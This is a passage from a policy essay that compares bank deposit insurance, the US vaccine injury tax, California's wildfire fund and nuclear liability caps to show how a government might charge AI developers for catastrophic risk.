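The FDIC also had to estimate risks after a quiet period, since very few banks had failed in the several years before 2006. Its model for small banks therefore predicted whether examiners would lower a bank's rating in the next year, which the agency used as a substitute for failure. An AI regulator might use bad test results or minor incidents in the same way.

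The substitute performed poorly just before the crisis. The FDIC later tested how well its old and new methods, using 2006 data, would have separated the banks that failed in the next three years from those that survived. On a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, the old method scored 0.35. The new method, which estimated failure directly, scored 0.70, but the test favors it because the agency built it using some of the same failures.

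Even after the financial crisis, too few large banks had failed for the FDIC to build a model from their failures. It instead asked its own specialists to rank the banks by risk, then looked for financial measures that would have predicted the specialists' ranking. A similar approach could help an AI agency rank developers, but not set the overall level of their charges.

### When the bank fund ran out

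The FDIC's deposit insurance fund held $52.4 billion at the end of 2007, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Deposit and Share Insurance*. Two years later it had a deficit of $20.9 billion. In 2009 the FDIC imposed a special charge on banks and made them pay three years of premiums early. Depositors kept their insured money throughout, because the FDIC could still charge thousands of banks and the government backed the fund.

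The fund needed more money again after Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank failed in March 2023. The government protected all deposits at both banks, including those above the usual insurance limit of $250,000. The FDIC estimated at the time that protecting the uninsured deposits would cost about $16 billion. To recover that cost, it charged other banks a special assessment based on their own uninsured deposits. The first $5 billion of each bank's uninsured deposits was exempt, so most small banks paid nothing.

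The special assessment came too late to affect how the two failed banks behaved. It also charged the surviving banks according to one feature of their business rather than their overall chance of failing. It worked well as a way to recover money, but it depended on other banks being healthy enough to pay.

### A vaccine tax that became flat

In the 1980s, lawsuits over injuries drove several companies out of the American vaccine market. Congress created a program that pays compensation for certain injuries without requiring proof that a manufacturer was at fault, and shielded manufacturers from most lawsuits. Since 1988, an excise tax on each dose has funded compensation for injuries from vaccines given after the program began.

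The original rates roughly followed the compensation that Congress expected each vaccine to require. The tax per dose was $4.56 for the combined diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis vaccine, $4.44 for measles, mumps and rubella, and 29 cents for polio. It was only six cents for the diphtheria and tetanus vaccine, which lacked the pertussis component that Congress considered the main source of injuries.

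Even these rates did little to reward a safer product. A newer pertussis vaccine caused fewer reactions, but the law put it in the same category as the old one, so manufacturers paid $4.56 for either. A manufacturer that improved its vaccine would save nothing unless Congress changed the rate. Safety regulators and doctors had much more influence than the charge over which version children received.

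In 1997 Congress replaced the existing vaccine tax rates with a tax of 75 cents for each disease a vaccine prevents. The tax on the diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis vaccine fell to $2.25, while the tax on the version without pertussis rose from six cents to $1.50. The new tax is simple to calculate and easy to apply to new vaccines, but it is not based on risk.

The US tax on vaccines finances an injury compensation fund that now holds more than $4 billion. Vaccine injuries suit such a fund because Americans receive millions of doses every year and serious injuries are rare. Each award is small compared with the fund, and the number of claims changes slowly enough for Congress to adjust the tax. A fund for ordinary AI accidents could work the same way, but a single trillion-dollar loss would be about 250 times as large as the whole vaccine fund.

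### California's wildfire fund

California's wildfire fund is a closer match for rare, expensive disasters. Under state law, an electric utility can owe damages for a fire its equipment starts even if it was not negligent. Such claims drove Pacific Gas and Electric, the state's largest utility, into bankruptcy in January 2019. That July, the state passed Assembly Bill 1054, which created a $21 billion fund to pay claims above about the first $1 billion each year.

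Customers provide half the money through their electricity bills, and the shareholders of three utilities provide the rest. Pacific Gas and Electric pays 64.2% of the shareholders' half, Southern California Edison 31.5%, and San Diego Gas & Electric 4.3%. These shares reflect how much land in each company's territory has a high fire risk, with an adjustment for safety work. But the law fixed the percentages in 2019, so a utility that became safer afterwards did not pay less.

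The fund encourages utilities to be careful mainly by requiring repayment. If regulators find that a utility behaved unreasonably, the utility must repay what the fund spent on its fire, usually up to a limit based on the value of its network. Edison's limit is about $4 billion, so if the fund paid $20 billion for one fire, Edison would repay at most a fifth. Utilities have cleared more vegetation and replaced more equipment since 2019, but the state also requires detailed safety plans, so it is hard to tell how much the fund contributed.

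The Eaton fire of January 2025 destroyed more than 9,000 buildings near Los Angeles and killed 19 people. Suspicion soon fell on Southern California Edison's power lines. State officials warned that if the company was responsible, claims from this one fire could use up the state's entire wildfire fund, which was less than six years old and was supposed to last much longer.

In September 2025 California passed Senate Bill 254, which could add $18 billion in funding by 2045, again half from customers and half from shareholders. Edison's share of the shareholder half rose to about 48%, the same as Pacific Gas and Electric's. The bill therefore shifts some of the cost to Edison, the company suspected of causing the latest disastrous fire, but only after that fire happened.

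### What these cases mean for an AI charge

All four schemes had advantages that an AI charge would lack. Losses from banks and vaccines had long records, and nuclear engineers could model how a reactor might fail. Each scheme had many payers, many similar events, or both. The state also survived every disaster and could collect more money afterwards.

The small number of AI developers is a particular problem. To match the $15 billion that 95 reactors can contribute after an accident, five developers would have to pay $3 billion each. Together they would cover only 1.5% of a $1 trillion loss. California's fund includes just three utilities, but it can also charge millions of electricity customers who cannot switch suppliers. AI customers could cancel their subscriptions, so in practice taxpayers would have to cover the rest of the loss.

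None of the schemes kept a charge that accurately matched each company's risk. Governments set rates by size or fixed them for years, and the FDIC, which came closest, developed its current method only after more than two decades and hundreds of bank failures. An AI charge is therefore likely to begin as a rough rate on computing power, with a few broad safety classes. New developers could start in the most expensive class until they had evidence of good safeguards, as new banks did from 2007. The law should set a date for reviewing the classes, because Congress may leave a bad formula in place for a long time, as it did with the vaccine tax and the bank premiums.

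Nuclear power in 1957 is the closest precedent for charging for a loss that nobody has yet observed. No American commercial plant had had a major accident, and insurers had almost no claims to learn from. A government study that year estimated that a severe accident might kill 3,400 people and cause up to $7 billion in property damage. Congress nevertheless capped the industry's liability at $560 million, 8% of the property damage estimate, and based the fee for government indemnity on the reactor's size.

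That was enough to start an industry, one of the law's two aims. The other was to make sure that victims would be paid, which the government could promise because it expected to survive any reactor accident. No earlier scheme provides a precedent for AI disasters that a government might not survive.
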